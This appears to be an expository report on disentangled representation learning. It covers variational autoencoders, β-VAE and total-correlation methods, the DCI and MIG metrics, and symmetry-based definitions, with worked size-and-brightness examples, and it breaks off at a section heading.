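# Disentangled representations: why latents should not mix generative factors, and why meaning also requires simple maps

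## Latent variables, generative factors and what mixing means

Disentangled representation learning is a branch of machine learning that studies how models describe their inputs internally. A model receives a digital photograph as a long list of pixel values, most of which mean little on their own. Many models therefore compute a much shorter list of numbers from the pixels and use it for the rest of their computation. Each number in the short list is a *latent*, and the whole list is the *representation*. Researchers call a representation disentangled when it keeps apart the properties of the world that produced the data, so that, for example, one latent varies with an object's size and another with its brightness. They have not agreed on what keeping these properties apart requires, or on whether a latent that varies with a single property will make sense to a person who looks at it.

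### From image to latents and back

The part of a model that computes latents from an image is the *encoder*, and the part that produces an image from latents is the *decoder*. An *autoencoder* is an encoder followed by a decoder, trained together so that the output image matches the input image. With enough units in the middle layer, such a network could simply copy the pixels. *Advances in Variational Inference* (2017) describes the usual safeguard, an hourglass shape with only a few units at the narrowest point, so the network must learn a compact description of the image.

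Much of the work on disentanglement uses a probabilistic relative, the variational autoencoder, which Kingma and Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). Here the encoder produces, for each image, a distribution over possible latents, typically a bell curve with its own centre and width for every latent. Training draws a sample from that distribution, hands it to the decoder, and adjusts both networks to raise the score

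E[log p(x | m)] − KL( q(m | x) ‖ p(m) ),

where x is the image, m the list of latents, q(m | x) the encoder's distribution and p(x | m) the decoder's. The expectation E[log p(x | m)] is high when the decoder can rebuild the image from the sampled latents. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution strays from p(m), a distribution that the designer fixes beforehand and calls the prior. In Kingma and Welling's worked example the prior is a standard bell curve for each latent, all of them independent. Without the sampling noise and the pull towards the prior, an ordinary autoencoder remains.

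*An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) describes the encoder as an approximate inverse of the decoder. The latents it recovers need not be the causes of the image, because neither part of the score refers to size, brightness or any other property of a scene. The score rewards latents from which the decoder can rebuild the image, and many different lists of latents make that possible.

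### Generative factors and dSprites

A *generative factor* is a property of the world that helps determine the observed data. For a photograph, the factors include the light sources, the shapes of the objects and the materials of their surfaces. These factors interact. For example, a shadow across an object can look like an edge. Nobody has a complete list of the factors behind an ordinary photograph, let alone their values, so nobody can directly check whether a model's latents match them.

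Researchers get round this by using artificial images, for which they choose the factors themselves. Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017) published one such collection, *dSprites*, which they describe as a "unit test" of disentanglement. Each image is 64 by 64 pixels and shows one white shape on black. Five factors vary: shape (square, ellipse or heart), size (6 values), rotation (40 values), horizontal position (32 values) and vertical position (32 values). The collection contains every combination exactly once, which makes 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 images. Knowing one factor therefore gives no information about the others, which is almost never true of real data.

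The collection is still in use. *Disentanglement in Difference* (2025) tests a new method on it and on 3DShapes, a set of 480,000 colour images with six factors, including the colours of the floor, wall and object.

### Three codes for size and brightness

Even dSprites is too complex for working through a definition by hand, so we will use a smaller example from here on. An object has a size s and a brightness b, each a number between 0 and 1. The two are independent, and every value is equally likely. An encoder must turn the object into two latents, m1 and m2. We will consider three ways it could do this.

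The *plain code* copies the factors: m1 = s and m2 = b.

The *mixed code* has two latents, m1 = (s + b)/2 and m2 = (s − b)/2, which each depend on both factors. In this report, *mixing* means that one latent depends on two or more generative factors.

The *shuffled code* leaves brightness alone, m2 = b, and scrambles size. Cut the range of s into ten equal bins, numbered 0 to 9, and move them around without changing anything inside a bin. In the version used here, bins 0 to 9 go to places 7, 2, 9, 4, 0, 6, 1, 8, 3 and 5, in that order. A size of 0.25 lies in the middle of bin 2; bin 2 moves to place 9; so m1 = 0.95. (The single value s = 1 has probability zero and plays no part.)

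| Object | s | b | Plain (m1, m2) | Mixed (m1, m2) | Shuffled (m1, m2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: small, bright | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.25, 0.80 | 0.525, −0.275 | 0.95, 0.80 |
| B: slightly larger, as bright | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.35, 0.80 | 0.575, −0.225 | 0.45, 0.80 |
| C: large, dim | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.85, 0.20 | 0.525, 0.325 | 0.35, 0.20 |

Objects A and C have almost nothing in common, yet both have m1 = 0.525 in the mixed code. In the shuffled code, the m1 values of A and B, which look nearly alike, differ by half the scale, while those of B and C, which differ greatly in size, are close.

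All three codes still contain the same information. The plain code gives s and b directly. In the mixed code, s = m1 + m2 and b = m1 − m2, so for object C, s = 0.525 + 0.325 = 0.85 and b = 0.525 − 0.325 = 0.20. In the shuffled code, b is m2, and a ten-row table recovers s by mapping each bin of m1 back to its original position. The codes differ in how they arrange the information, which can matter a good deal. Higgins, Racanière and Rezende (2022), in *Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence*, compare this to the adoption of decimal notation, which didn't change the information in a number but let people solve many more numerical problems efficiently.

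### Interventions, common causes and mutual information

The definitions in later sections lean on two tools, one from the study of causes and one from the study of information.

An *intervention* sets a factor to a chosen value, regardless of what would normally determine it. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, do(s ← 0.9) means that someone sets the size to 0.9, which is different from observing that the size is 0.9. In the running example, this distinction doesn't matter for brightness, because s and b are independent. Suppose instead that the objects are toys from two factories, one making mostly large bright toys and the other mostly small dim ones. Size and brightness are now correlated through a common cause, the factory. A buyer who sees that a toy is large has reason to expect it to be bright, but a small dim toy stretched to twice its size stays dim. In symbols,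 p(b | s = 0.9) differs from p(b), while p(b | do(s ← 0.9)) equals p(b).

Factors can therefore be correlated and still be changed separately. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) bases its account on this. It counts a set of factors as disentangled when, with their common causes held fixed, forcing any of the factors to new values does not change the distribution of the others. Sampling bias, which affects most collected data, is one source of correlation it considers. On the factory data, the plain code's two latents would be correlated because they copy two correlated factors. So a method that requires statistically independent latents would reject the plain code there, although each latent follows one factor perfectly.

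Going from object A to object B is an intervention that raises s by 0.1 and holds b fixed. In the plain code, m1 rises by 0.1 and m2 doesn't change. In the mixed code, both latents rise by 0.05. In the shuffled code, m1 drops by 0.5 and m2 doesn't change.

*Mutual information*, written I(X; Y), measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero exactly when the two are independent, so any form of dependence makes it positive. For the plain code, I(m1; b) = 0. For the mixed code, I(m1; b) = 0.5 in natural units, or about 0.72 bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. (The sum s + b has an entropy of 0.5. Once b is known, only s remains uncertain, and its entropy on this scale is 0.) Some values of m1 narrow down brightness more than others. If m1 = 0.9, then s + b = 1.8 and brightness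 must be at least 0.8, whereas m1 = 0.525 leaves nearly every brightness possible.

In both the shuffled code and the plain one, I(m1; b) is zero and m1 determines s. Mutual information does not change when a one-to-one map relabels a variable's values, so it can detect mixing but not shuffling.

### Where the idea came from

The idea of a disentangled representation is older than the term. Schmidhuber (1992), in *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization*, credits the notion of a factorial code to Barlow, Kaushal and Mitchison (1989), in *Finding Minimum Entropy Codes*. Such a code describes an input with statistically independent symbols, so the probability of the input is the product of the probabilities of its symbols. Schmidhuber looked for codes with binary symbols, from which the input could be reconstructed and in which each symbol was independent of all the rest. He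 gave each symbol its own predictor, a small network trained to guess that symbol from the others, and trained the code to make the guesses fail. As an example of what this might achieve, he gave a scene with several objects in unrelated positions, where a factorial code would use different symbols for the positions of different objects. He described his own experiments as toy experiments.

Schmidhuber's criterion can be applied to the three codes above if we drop its requirement that symbols be binary. All three codes allow reconstruction, and the plain and shuffled codes also have independent latents. The mixed code's latents are uncorrelated but not independent. When m1 is close to 0, both factors must be small, so m2 must be close to 0 too. Schmidhuber noted that independence is a stronger condition than the absence of correlation. His criterion therefore rules out the mixed code in this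 example, but it gives no reason to prefer the plain code to the shuffled one.

Hinton and Zemel trained autoencoders with an objective meant to find non-linear factorial codes. Two decades later, researchers were using today's vocabulary. *Disentangling Factors of Variation via Generative Entangling* (2012) uses photographs of faces to explain the problem. A person's identity has no bearing on their expression, but it may well have a much larger effect on the pixels. A representation that separates identity from expression would suit both a program that recognises people and one that recognises smiles.

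Bengio, Courville and Vincent turned this into a general recommendation in their review *Representation Learning* (2012, final version 2013). They argued that when the task is unknown, as it often is, or when the same features must serve several tasks, the safest course is to separate as many factors as possible while discarding as little information as is practical. If the task is known, features can instead be trained to ignore whatever is irrelevant to it. They saw the resemblance to independent component analysis, a statistical method for splitting signals into independent sources, but doubted that its simplest, linear form could capture how factors produce real images. They also admitted that they did not know how to turn "separate the factors" into something a computer could optimise. Higgins and colleagues recount that neuroscientists had meanwhile arrived at a similar hypothesis about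 vision in the brain, called "untangling".

Reuse across tasks is an engineering reason to want disentangled latents, and it holds even if nobody ever looks at them. Interpretability researchers, who try to make models understandable to people, took up disentanglement because explanations in terms of raw inputs had turned out to be ambiguous. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a picture of a red sports car that a model labels "positive". A map of the most influential pixels doesn't show whether the model responded to a car, to redness or to sportiness. An explanation in terms of latents could settle that if each latent stood for something a person recognises, so disentangled latents looked like natural candidates. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, point out that this assumes the factors that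 generated the data are themselves interpretable. They knew of no earlier work that had compared the standard measures of disentanglement with what people understand.

### Where the views part

In their 2019 introduction, Kingma and Welling describe the search for "disentangled, semantically meaningful, statistically independent and causal factors of variation". The phrase groups four properties together, but the examples above show that some can occur without others. The shuffled code has independent latents but no obvious meaning, and the factory's toys have factors that are causally separate but statistically dependent. Much of the disagreement in the field is about which of these properties a definition of disentanglement should require.

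Researchers disagree about what counts as one factor and whether each factor needs its own latent. A sprite's position, for example, takes two numbers and could be counted as one factor or two. Some definitions require a separate latent for each factor, while others require only a separate block of latents. On another view, individual latents have no special status. The mixed code is then acceptable, because s can be found along a fixed direction, the one in which m1 and m2 rise together.

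Each latent in the shuffled code depends on only one factor, but m1 jumps around as an object slowly grows. If unmixing is enough for disentanglement, this code counts as disentangled, and anyone who holds that view has to explain why its unreadability doesn't count against it. Those who reject the view have to specify how simple the map from factor to latent must be.

Size and brightness are generative factors that most people have words for. Marconato and colleagues distinguish generative factors from a person's *concepts*, the properties that this person recognises and can name. The two may differ. For example, a colour-blind observer cannot tell apart certain wavelengths of light that helped produce the image. They call a suitable match between latents and a person's concepts *alignment*, a usage unrelated to the alignment of AI systems with human values. A representation could separate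 every generative factor perfectly and still fail to match the concepts of the person reading it.

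## The view that each factor should have its own coordinate

The simplest way to keep generative factors apart is to give each one its own latent, so that latents and factors match one to one. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, take their version of this view from the review by Bengio, Courville and Vincent. In that version, a change in one latent should correspond to a change in one factor, and the latent should hardly respond to changes in the other factors.

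The best argument for this view is that people read latents one at a time. Someone who wants to know what m1 does will usually vary m1 alone, run the decoder and look at the images. Under the plain code only the object's size changes, so "size" is an obvious name for m1. Under the mixed code the object grows and brightens together, and English has no everyday word for that. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022), in *GlanceNets*, give the example of a latent that blends head tilt, hair colour and nose size. They focus on classifiers that score each label by a weighted sum of latents, where the weights also serve as an explanation of the decision. If a latent mixes three factors, a reader can't tell from its weight which of the three mattered. They allow an exception for factors with compatible meanings, since the axes of a map are still easy to use after being rotated, but they rule out mixing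 anyway to be cautious.

This arrangement has other useful properties. Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, point out that when an object moves, its position latents change but its class and pose latents do not. Kim and Mnih add that a program that should not depend on some factor can drop the latent that encodes it.

With K factors and K latents, Eastwood and Williams consider the ideal representation to be the list of factors itself, in any order and with each factor possibly rescaled. If there are more latents than factors, the extra latents should be dead, meaning that they carry no information about any factor.

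### Training for independence

A training algorithm can't use a definition in terms of factors if it has no access to the factors. Kim and Mnih wanted to avoid labels because people have to supply them, which is costly, and may label inconsistently or leave out factors they find hard to identify. But statistical independence is a property of the latents alone, so a program can estimate it without any information about what each latent stands for.

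Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, got a long way with a very small change to the variational autoencoder. They multiplied the second part of its score by a number β greater than 1:

E[log p(x | m)] − β · KL( q(m | x) ‖ p(m) ).

The reconstruction term is unchanged, but the second term now penalises departures from the prior more heavily, and under that prior the latents are independent. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) describes the heavier penalty as limiting the latents' capacity, which encourages a more factorised representation.

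It was not obvious why this should separate factors. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, looked for the reason by splitting the KL term, averaged over the whole dataset, into three parts:

I(x; m) + KL( q(m) ‖ q(m1) q(m2) ⋯ ) + Σⱼ KL( q(mⱼ) ‖ p(mⱼ) ).

Here q(m) is the distribution of latents over all images. The first part is the mutual information between image and latents, and the last part measures how far each latent's distribution is from its prior. The middle part is the *total correlation*, which is zero exactly when the latents are independent. It is 0 for the plain and shuffled codes and 1 − ln 2, or about 0.31 nats, for the mixed code.

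β multiplies all three parts, and the first of them causes trouble. Penalising I(x; m) removes information about the image, so a large β gives poor reconstructions and, in severe cases, leaves too little information to recover the factors at all. Two groups independently proposed to penalise only the total correlation more heavily. Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE keeps the ordinary score and subtracts γ times the total correlation. The β-TCVAE of Chen and colleagues splits the KL term as above and multiplies only the middle part by β. The two objectives are the same if β = 1 + γ.

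The methods differ in how they estimate the total correlation, which takes too much computation to calculate exactly during training. Kim and Mnih take the latents for a batch of images and shuffle the values of each latent separately among the images. This preserves each latent's distribution but removes any dependence between latents. They train a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the original lists of latents from the shuffled ones. They use its output probabilities to estimate the total correlation, and train the encoder to reduce that estimate. Chen and colleagues compute a weighted estimate directly from each batch, so they do not need a second network.

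Kim and Mnih argue that if a fixed number of independent factors generated the data, a representation with one factor per latent will have independent latents, so a search for good representations can start among those with independent latents. *Early Visual Concept Learning* (2016), a forerunner of β-VAE, also drew on neuroscience for its constraints, including statistical independence and the reduction of redundancy. Chen and colleagues wrote that many researchers considered independence a good starting point, but that there was no strong evidence linking it to disentanglement.

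In experiments on dSprites and a set of artificial faces, models with lower total correlation had higher disentanglement scores, averaged over 40 random starts per setting. The relation was strong for β-TCVAE and weaker for β-VAE. Kim and Mnih compared FactorVAE with β-VAE on dSprites at about the same reconstruction error, and FactorVAE's best average score was around 0.82 against 0.73 for β-VAE. Both models captured position and size well but rotation and shape poorly. The random start also mattered. About half of the β-TCVAE runs scored relatively well, but others with the same settings could score poorly. The β-TCVAE and FactorVAE teams each scored their method with a metric they had introduced in the same paper, so these results depend on how well those metrics measure disentanglement.

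### Disentanglement, completeness and informativeness

Eastwood and Williams thought a single score hid too much, so their DCI framework scores three properties separately. *Disentanglement* is the degree to which each latent captures at most one factor. *Completeness* is the degree to which a single latent captures each factor. *Informativeness* is how well one can predict the factors from the latents.

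The calculation needs data with known factors. For each factor j, a regressor (a program that predicts a number) is trained to predict that factor from all the latents. The entry Rᵢⱼ of the importance matrix R measures how much the regressor for factor j relies on latent i. Eastwood and Williams used two kinds of regressor. The lasso is a linear regression with a penalty that drives small weights to zero. For the lasso, Rᵢⱼ is the size of latent i's weight. A random forest averages many decision trees, and Rᵢⱼ is the share of the trees' splits that use latent i.

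To score latent i, divide its row of R by the row's total, so that the entries sum to 1:

Pᵢⱼ = Rᵢⱼ / (Rᵢ₁ + … + Rᵢ_K).

The disentanglement of latent i is 1 minus the entropy of that row, with logarithms to base K:

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ,

where 0 · log 0 counts as 0. If a latent matters to one factor only, its row has no spread and Dᵢ = 1. If it matters equally to all K factors, the entropy is 1 and Dᵢ = 0. The overall score is an average over latents, weighted by each latent's share of the total importance in R, so dead latents hardly count. Completeness uses the same formula on the columns of R, with the number of latents as the base. Informativeness is the regressors' prediction error, so lower is better.

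For the plain code, only m1 helps to predict s and only m2 helps to predict b:

R = [1 0; 0 1], so P₁ = (1, 0) and D₁ = 1 + 1·log₂ 1 + 0 = 1.

The second latent also scores 1, and so does the code as a whole.

For the mixed code, s = m1 + m2 and b = m1 − m2. The two latents have the same spread, so after standardisation every weight has the same size, 1/√2 or about 0.71:

R = [0.71 0.71; 0.71 0.71], so P₁ = (½, ½) and D₁ = 1 + ½·log₂ ½ + ½·log₂ ½ = 1 − ½ − ½ = 0.

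The second latent scores 0 as well. Completeness is also 0, since each factor depends equally on both latents. The prediction error is zero for both codes, so they differ only in the other two scores.

The choice of regressor makes a large difference. Eastwood and Williams rendered 200,000 images of a teapot with five factors: viewing azimuth (the direction around the pot), viewing elevation, and the amounts of red, green and blue. They trained several models with ten latents each.

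| Model | Disentanglement, lasso | Disentanglement, random forest | Prediction error, lasso | Prediction error, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components analysis | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| VAE | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| β-VAE (β = 6) | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| InfoGAN | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

Principal components analysis is a classical linear method. InfoGAN trains an image generator to keep high mutual information between chosen latents and the images. Raising β from 1 to 6 barely changed the disentanglement scores, while replacing the lasso with a forest raised all of them. A forest can fit curved and jagged relations that a linear model cannot, so it scores the shuffled code as high as the plain one. Partly for this reason, Marconato and colleagues used a linear regressor in *GlanceNets* to test indirectly how simple the map from factor to latent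 is.

### The mutual information gap

Chen and colleagues wanted a score that did not depend on training a classifier or regressor. For each factor, they compute its mutual information with every latent, take the difference between the highest value and the second highest, and divide by the factor's entropy H. The *mutual information gap*, or MIG, is the average over factors:

MIG = average over j of [ I(best latent; factor j) − I(second-best latent; factor j) ] / H(factor j).

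They gave two reasons for using the gap instead of the highest value alone. First, when latents mix factors, as in the mixed code, several latents tend to carry a fair amount of information about each factor, so the gap shrinks. Second, once one latent captures a factor, there is no benefit in other latents carrying information about it too.

MIG differs from DCI's disentanglement score on the second reason. Two more codes for the running example show this, with size and brightness each taking ten equally likely levels, numbered 0 to 9. The *duplicated code* has three latents, s, s and b. The *packed code* writes both factors into one two-digit number, m1 = 10 × size level + brightness level, and leaves m2 constant.

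| Code | DCI disentanglement | DCI completeness | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Duplicated | 1 | 0.68 | 0.5 |
| Packed | 0 | 1 | 1 |

(The DCI values assume a forest that divides its splits evenly between identical latents.) In the duplicated code, each latent depends on only one factor, so disentanglement is perfect, but the MIG gap for size is zero because two latents are equally informative about it. DCI records the duplication separately, under completeness. The packed code gets the maximum MIG score although its only informative latent depends on both factors. MIG detects mixing when it spreads a factor over several latents, but misses it when a single latent fully encodes two factors. Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2020) make the general point in *Measuring Disentanglement* that MIG measures completeness and does not directly measure disentanglement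 in DCI's sense.

### Why completeness can go

If the aim is understanding, the duplicated code is hardly worse than the plain one. Varying the first latent changes the size, and reading the second reveals it. Marconato and colleagues therefore leave completeness out of their requirements in *GlanceNets*. They accept several latents for one factor, even slightly different transformations of it, as long as each responds to that factor alone. Duplication has two drawbacks, though neither makes a latent's meaning unclear. The list of latents is longer, and someone who changes one copy of the size but not the other gives the decoder a combination that no real object would produce.

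Insisting on completeness can do harm because some factors do not fit on a line. An angle runs from 0° to 360° and then starts again, so a single latent has to jump somewhere, and two nearly identical views end up at opposite ends of the scale. Carbonneau and colleagues note that using both the sine and cosine of the angle avoids the jump. Eastwood and Williams found that InfoGAN had learned something similar by itself, with two latents that resembled scaled sine and cosine functions of the teapot's azimuth. Carbonneau and colleagues add that facial expression is unlikely to fit into one dimension, and that a voice depends on many simpler properties that even speech experts cannot fully list.

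Factors split across latents are harder to reconcile with the one-latent view than plain copies are. A reader can recover the size from any one copy of it, but can't recover an angle from its cosine alone, because the cosine is 0.5 at both 60° and 300°. The sine is needed to distinguish them. The two latents have a clear meaning together, but each probably means little alone. So the argument for dropping completeness is strong for duplicates, but for split factors it amounts to an argument for reading latents in groups.

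### Metrics that disagree

β-VAE came with a metric of its own. Fix one factor, draw pairs of images that share its value but differ at random in everything else, and average the absolute differences between their latents. A linear classifier then has to guess from these averages which factor was the same. If a latent holds the fixed factor, its difference is zero and the guess is easy. Kim and Mnih found a serious flaw in this. When a model has separated all factors but one, the classifier can identify the missing factor by elimination, since none of the differences is zero. They show a β-VAE that tracks position and size on dSprites, ignores rotation completely, and scores 100 per cent with shape left out of the test.

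Kim and Mnih's replacement metric also fixes a factor, but identifies it from the latent that varies least. The two metrics agreed only moderately about which models were better, with a rank correlation of 0.44, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Kim and Mnih call this fairly high, but it looks low for two metrics meant to measure the same thing.

Later work added more metrics and tried to classify them. *Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations and Their Evaluation* (2020) distinguishes scores that require interventions on factors, such as the two just described, from scores computed from a matrix relating factors to latents, such as DCI and MIG. *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations* (2019) blames the unsatisfying state of the field partly on a lack of robust metrics, and proposes another three-part account, based on informativeness, separability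 and interpretability.

Carbonneau and colleagues tested how the choice of metric affects which model someone would pick. They trained β-VAEs with 36 combinations of β and number of latents, on one dataset of cars and another of toys, and ranked the models by each metric. The rankings often correlated only weakly, and sometimes negatively. Different metrics would have led to different choices of model, even when they were meant to measure the same property.

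To find out why, they built codes by hand, so that the right answer was known. In one experiment, each of eight latents blended two neighbouring factors in equal parts. The β-VAE metric still gave a perfect score, because fixing a factor reduces the differences in exactly two latents, and the classifier can identify each factor by its pair. In another, four factors had two identical latents each. DCI with a forest gave 1.0 for disentanglement and 0.7 for completeness, while MIG gave 0.0. When two factors had four identical latents each, completeness fell to 0.4, but MIG stayed at 0.0 because it measures only the gap between the top two latents. The lasso version of DCI gave perfect completeness in both cases, because the penalty made it discard the spare copies.

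Some of the disagreement is legitimate, because the metrics measure different properties, but some comes from how they are computed. Metrics based on mutual information usually sort values into bins, and noise that pushes values into neighbouring bins lowers a code's score even if the code mixes no factors. The lasso version of DCI gave latents that were pure noise a disentanglement score above 0.3. Carbonneau and colleagues prefer DCI with a random forest, though it needs careful tuning and more computation than any other metric they tried. They also recommend scoring each property and each factor separately. That seems right, since a "disentanglement score" alone could describe almost any code in the table above.

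### Independence and matching are different properties

The main objection to this line of work is that its methods train latents to be independent, which does not ensure that they match the factors, as its definition requires. If s and b in the running example followed independent bell curves with the same spread, the two latents of the mixed code would be fully independent, by a peculiarity of bell curves. Their total correlation would be 0, but so would their DCI disentanglement. Eastwood and Williams concede that their disentanglement and completeness scores are not valid when the data determine the factors only up to a rotation, as here, though their informativeness score still is. A later proof established that independence alone cannot identify the factors, even when they don't follow bell curves.

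Latents can also match factors without being independent, as the plain code does on the toys from the two factories. A heavy enough penalty on total correlation would favour a different code there, which removes the dependence but no longer matches the factors.

Kim and Mnih anticipated half of this. They call low total correlation "necessary but not sufficient", and point out that an encoder that ignores the image and always returns the prior has a total correlation of zero. The reconstruction term excludes such encoders, as they intend, but it doesn't exclude the bell-curve example, where the mixed latents allow perfect reconstruction. Low total correlation is also necessary only if the factors themselves are independent. Kim and Mnih assume this, and admit that it is more realistic for synthetic data than for most real data.

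Chen and colleagues give a better reply by testing what happens when the assumption fails. They took artificial faces that varied only in azimuth and elevation and sampled some combinations of the two angles up to four times as often as others. In one sampling scheme, the angles were correlated. β-TCVAE could still separate the angles under every scheme, and did so more often than β-VAE, although uneven sampling lowered the chance of success overall. So encouraging independent latents during training can help even when the factors themselves are not independent. But the test covers only two factors and mild bias, so it is weak evidence about photographs, where factors may depend on each other far more strongly.

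The objection weakens the methods more than the definition. Someone who wants one factor per latent can still treat independence as a rule of thumb, use labels where they exist, and judge the result by DCI. Carbonneau and colleagues challenge the definition itself. They argue that the factors in a perfect representation remain separate after it is rotated, and that a good metric should recognise this from the right point of view. A defender of one latent per factor has to answer that a reader needs to know that point of view too, because the reader sees m1 and m2 but not the rotation that would recover the factors from them.

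## The view that each symmetry of the world should have its own subspace

Under the one-latent view, a code fails if it separates the factors only after a rotation. In *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018) proposed a definition that such a code can meet. They start with changes to the world rather than a list of its factors. For example, moving an object sideways changes its horizontal position but not its height or colour. They call a change that affects some properties and preserves the rest a *symmetry*, and they want a separate part of the representation for each independent family of symmetries. The idea comes from physics, where, for example, conservation of momentum follows from the laws of nature being the same everywhere in space.

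### A grid that wraps around

Their example is an object on a grid that can step up, down, left or right, and that reappears at the opposite edge when it steps off. The object can also change colour, which we ignore for now. If the grid is ten by ten, we can write the object's state as (x, y), with both numbers from 0 to 9. A step right from (9, 4) then leads to (0, 4).

The moves "k steps right", for k from 0 to 9, form a *group*. Any two of them in succession have the same effect as one of the ten moves, the move with k = 0 does nothing, and every move has an inverse that undoes it (seven steps right undo three steps right). Bracketing a sequence of moves differently also doesn't change the result. Mathematicians call this group C₁₀, the cyclic group of order ten.

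A *group action* specifies what each member of a group does to each state. Here, moving k steps right changes (x, y) to (x + k, y), where sums wrap around at 10. The vertical moves form a second copy of C₁₀. The *direct product* of the two groups, C₁₀ × C₁₀, contains all 100 pairs of a horizontal and a vertical move, and the horizontal and vertical parts combine separately. Horizontal and vertical moves therefore commute, meaning their order doesn't matter. *Commutativity and Disentanglement from the Manifold Perspective* (2022) suggests that commuting is an intrinsic part of what makes factors separate.

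Let f be the whole route from a state w to its latents, through the image and the encoder. The map f is *equivariant* if

f(g · w) = g · f(w)

for every move g and every state w. Moving the object and then encoding it has to give the same latents as encoding it and then applying the corresponding change to the latents.

### The definition and its linear version

Suppose that the group of symmetries is a direct product G₁ × … × Gₙ. Higgins and colleagues call a representation disentangled *with respect to that decomposition* if it meets three conditions:

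1. The group acts on the space of latents.
2. The map f is equivariant.
3. The space of latents splits into subspaces Z₁, …, Zₙ, such that Gᵢ affects only Zᵢ and every other group leaves Zᵢ unchanged.

The linear version adds that each move must act on its subspace as multiplication by a matrix.

The obvious code for the grid, m1 = x and m2 = y, meets all three conditions. For the first, each step right adds 1 to m1 and each step up adds 1 to m2, wrapping around at 10. This is a group action because adding 3 and then 4 is the same as adding 7. For the second, moving the object one step right from (9, 4) and then encoding it gives (0, 4), and so does encoding it first and then adding 1 to m1. The two results also match for every other state and move. The third holds because horizontal moves change only m1 and vertical moves change only m2.

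The code fails the linear version. On a single latent, a linear step multiplies by some fixed number c. Ten steps bring the object back to where it started, so c¹⁰ = 1, and the only real solutions are 1 and −1, which cannot tell ten positions apart. Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019), in *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*, prove that a grid of this kind needs four latents. Higgins and colleagues had already shown how to use them, by giving each coordinate its own circle:

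f(x, y) = (cos 36°x, sin 36°x, cos 36°y, sin 36°y).

In this code, a step to the right rotates the first two latents by 36° and leaves the other two unchanged. Rotation is a linear map, so the code meets all the conditions.

The general definition rules out much less than it appears to. Higgins and colleagues point out that if f is one-to-one, the action on the latents can be copied from the world by decoding the latents, moving the object and encoding it again. Every one-to-one f is then equivariant, so only the third condition restricts the code. Someone could scramble the order of the ten columns completely, and the code would still pass as long as the rows kept their own latent.

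### How many latents, and along which axes

The definition settles two older disputes. The first is whether a factor may occupy several latents. The definition allows this and sometimes requires it. For example, all rotations in space have to share one subspace, because turns about different axes don't commute. If an arrow points straight up, along the z-axis, a quarter turn about the x-axis followed by one about the y-axis leaves it pointing along the negative y-axis, while the same turns in the opposite order leave it pointing along the positive x-axis. The group of rotations is therefore not a direct product of turns about the three axes, so rotation can't be split into one factor per axis. Rotation can still be separate from colour, since turning an object and recolouring it do commute.

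The second dispute is about whether the subspaces must line up with individual latents. Higgins and colleagues do not require this. Suppose that size and brightness in the running example wrapped around at 1, so that shifts in each formed a group. In the mixed code, a change in size would then move the latents along the direction in which m1 and m2 rise together, and a change in brightness would move them along the direction in which m1 rises and m2 falls. Those two directions are the subspaces, so the mixed code meets their definition, although its DCI disentanglement is 0. The mixing is a disadvantage for a person who reads one latent at a time, but not for a program that can multiply its inputs by a matrix.

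### Ten positions on a circle

The linear version excludes some scrambled codes, but it doesn't guarantee a code that people can read. The ten columns are enough to show this. Below are three ways of placing them on a circle; the last uses the order of the shuffled code.

| Column | Plain circle | Times-3 circle | Shuffled circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 0° | 252° |
| 1 | 36° | 108° | 72° |
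| 2 | 72° | 216° | 324° |
| 3 | 108° | 324° | 144° |

In the shuffled circle, columns 0 and 1 lie opposite each other, so their latents are v and −v. If a matrix A maps each column's latent to the next column's, then Av = −v. By linearity, A must then map −v back to v, which returns column 1 to column 0 instead of taking it to column 2, so no such matrix exists. Only 40 of the 3,628,800 ways to assign ten columns to ten evenly spaced points allow a linear step.

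The times-3 circle is among the 40. It puts column x at an angle of 108° times x, which gives every column its own point. Each step right is a rotation by 108°, so neighbouring columns are far apart on the circle. This code is exactly as linear and as equivariant as the plain one. But someone who turns the dial by 36° at a time will see the object jump between distant columns, from 0 to 7, 4, 1, 8 and so on.

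The group structure does not distinguish small moves from large ones. Repeating a one-column step visits all ten columns, and so does repeating a three-column step, so C₁₀ is the same group whichever is the basic move. Linear equivariance ensures that moves combine correctly in the latents, which is what a program needs for planning. A person also wants similar objects to have similar latents, and the definition doesn't require that.

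The standard measure shares this blind spot. Tonnaer, Pérez Rey and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement*, take images xₙ made by applying known transformations gₙ to one starting image, and undo each transformation in the latents. If the encoder is equivariant, all the results coincide. Their measure is the remaining spread,

average over n of ‖ R(gₙ)⁻¹ f(xₙ) − M ‖²,

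where R(gₙ) is the matrix for gₙ and M is the mean of the undone latents. A score of 0 is best. For rotations, they let R turn by a whole-number multiple of the true angle and keep the multiple that gives the lowest score. On the ten columns, the plain circle scores 0 with a multiple of 1, the times-3 circle scores 0 with a multiple of 3, and the shuffled circle can't do better than about 0.48.

### Factors that form no group

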